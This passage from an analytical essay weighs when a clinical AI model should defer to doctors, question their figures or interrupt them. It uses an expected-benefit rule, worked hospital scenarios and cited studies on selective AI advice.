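*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) turns this idea into a formal method much like the rule above. The software estimates how likely a person is to accept a piece of advice and whether the advice is more likely to be right than the person's own judgement. It also subtracts a penalty for the effort of resolving the disagreement, and withholds advice that is likely to do more harm than good. The researchers tested the method on real data combined with simulated behaviour. To do the same, a hospital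 would need many past decisions from each doctor, and the surgeons studied by Parisien and colleagues did not reason consistently from one scenario to the next.

### The rule in four situations

In the first situation, no action depends on the estimate. If the treatment threshold is 40%, the doctor will treat the embolism patient at either 85% or 52.9%. B is zero, so the assistant should defer. Supporters of flagging could object that the 85% may distort a later decision, such as whether to stop treatment after a negative test. The assistant can address this by rechecking the conflict when the test result arrives. Supporters of correction could object that a colleague may read the 85% in the meantime. This might justify a small mark beside the figure, but not an interruption. Supporters of deference may object even to a mark, because doctors who see many marks will stop noticing them.

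In the second situation, the doctor's action changes at the treatment threshold. If the threshold is 60%, the doctor should treat at 85% but not at 52.9%. B and H are then far from equal. By the earlier calculation, withholding treatment from 100 patients whose true chance of a clot is 52.9% gains about 18 units. If the doctor has found a swollen calf and the true chance is 85%, withholding treatment from 100 such patients loses 62.5 units.

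Suppose 60 of every 100 such jumps are mistakes and an unrecorded finding explains the other 40, so p is 0.6. If doctors respond to a bare correction as they did when CORA disagreed with them, r is 0.64 and h is 0.35, and correcting all 100 gains about 7 units and loses about 9. Asking a question in all 100 cases instead, with an r of 0.4 and an h of 0.05, gains about 4 and loses about 1. The assistant should therefore ask whether anything besides the test result changed the doctor's mind. If the doctor says no, a decision to treat is much more likely to be wrong, and the assistant should show the arithmetic.

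Supporters of each position could object to this plan. Those who favor deference could say that 0.6 is a guess. If unrecorded findings explained 80 of every 100 jumps, even the question would do slightly more harm than good. Those who favor flagging could prefer to leave the arithmetic to the doctor, although a doctor who has misread the test may not be able to do it. Those who favor correction could say that two messages waste time when one would do. The assistant could combine the two messages by giving the figure "unless something else has changed", but more doctors might then accept it without thinking.

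In the third situation, the patient needs urgent care, and the obstetrician is about to wait for a vaginal delivery because of the incoherent 65% estimate. Interrupting the obstetrician during a difficult labour is serious, but so is a permanent injury to the baby. Suppose B is 1,000, the harm H of a needless caesarean is 300, and c is 50. If p is 0.3, r is 0.4 and h is 0.05, the net gain is 109.5, which is more than c, so the assistant should speak. If B were only 100, the net gain would be 1.5, which is less than c, and the assistant should stay silent.

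The obstetrician has no time for a series of questions, so the assistant should give the result in one line, such as "Your figures for the two steps give 42%, not 65%. Do you still want to wait?" If nobody answers and the time for a safe caesarean is running out, the assistant should alert a second senior doctor. The hospital needs to agree this procedure with its staff beforehand.

Supporters of deference could object that the message may distract the team at a critical moment, while those who favor flagging may worry that the obstetrician cannot check a figure under such pressure. The assistant should therefore interrupt in this way only when no new finding could explain the conflict, as in this case.

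However large B is, the assistant should not change an order without a doctor's permission. Supporters of correction might want an exception when so much is at stake. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to agents built on language models, argues against treating missing authorization as just a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

In the fourth situation, the doctor asks for the calculation. The doctor has already chosen to spend time on it, so c is close to zero. The assistant should show its arithmetic and list every input. Supporters of deference could point out that h is not zero, because an input may be wrong, as it was with the older scanner. The assistant should therefore show how much the answer depends on the least certain input. Supporters of flagging might want the doctor to try the calculation first, which could teach more but would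 irritate a doctor who asked for the answer. Supporters of correction could want the assistant to add its own estimate, which it should do only if the doctor wants one and the hospital has checked how accurate such estimates are.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats p as known. When p is uncertain, the assistant can use its average for a single message, because the net gain is linear in p. If p is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30, for example, it can use 0.20. But an error in the average can turn an expected gain into a loss. With the first set of invented values, designers who assume a p of 0.20 expect each message to gain 4 units, before subtracting anything for the attention it takes up. If p is really 0.08, each message loses 1.4. Designers can reduce this risk by first running the assistant without showing its messages, while reviewers count how many of the decisions were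 wrong.

As another safeguard, a hospital could cap the number of messages per shift, with an exception for conflicts that threaten serious harm. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that asked simulated customers questions. A limit of one to three questions per task reduced the burden on the customer's attention by 36–73%, while the models kept 86–94% of their task score. A method that weighed each question's estimated benefit against its burden did not reduce the burden at all. The expected-benefit rule could fail in the same way if its estimates are poor.

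The rule also doesn't account for how one message affects the doctor's later decisions. Frequent corrections might teach doctors to combine probabilities or lead them to stop checking their own figures. Noti and Chen found that selective advice also helped people learn. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers how to divide decisions between software and people whose skill changes.

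Silence can also affect whether people accept later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 members of the public make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the AI explained that it would advise selectively, then withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. Among participants who rated themselves as experts, acceptance of its advice on the last two decisions was 53.3% when it had withheld advice earlier and 38.2% when it had always advised. Among participants who didn't, acceptance was 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

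The AI withheld advice at random and its advice was always sound, so better advice cannot explain the increase among experts. If doctors respond like the self-rated experts, staying silent about harmless conflicts could raise r for the important ones. It might also raise h, since people who are more willing to accept advice may accept more bad advice. The experiment could not test this because it included no bad advice.

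Finally, setting B and H equal in the rule can give the wrong answer. In the German screening study, radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 mammograms and accepted it for 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests, which found 204 cancers, so 337 women were recalled but not diagnosed with cancer. If a needless recall did as much harm as finding a cancer did good, the alerts did more harm than good. Leaving aside the radiologists' time, the alerts were worthwhile only if finding a cancer did more than about 1.7 times as much good as a needless recall did harm. That threshold may be somewhat higher, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of the cancers without the alert.
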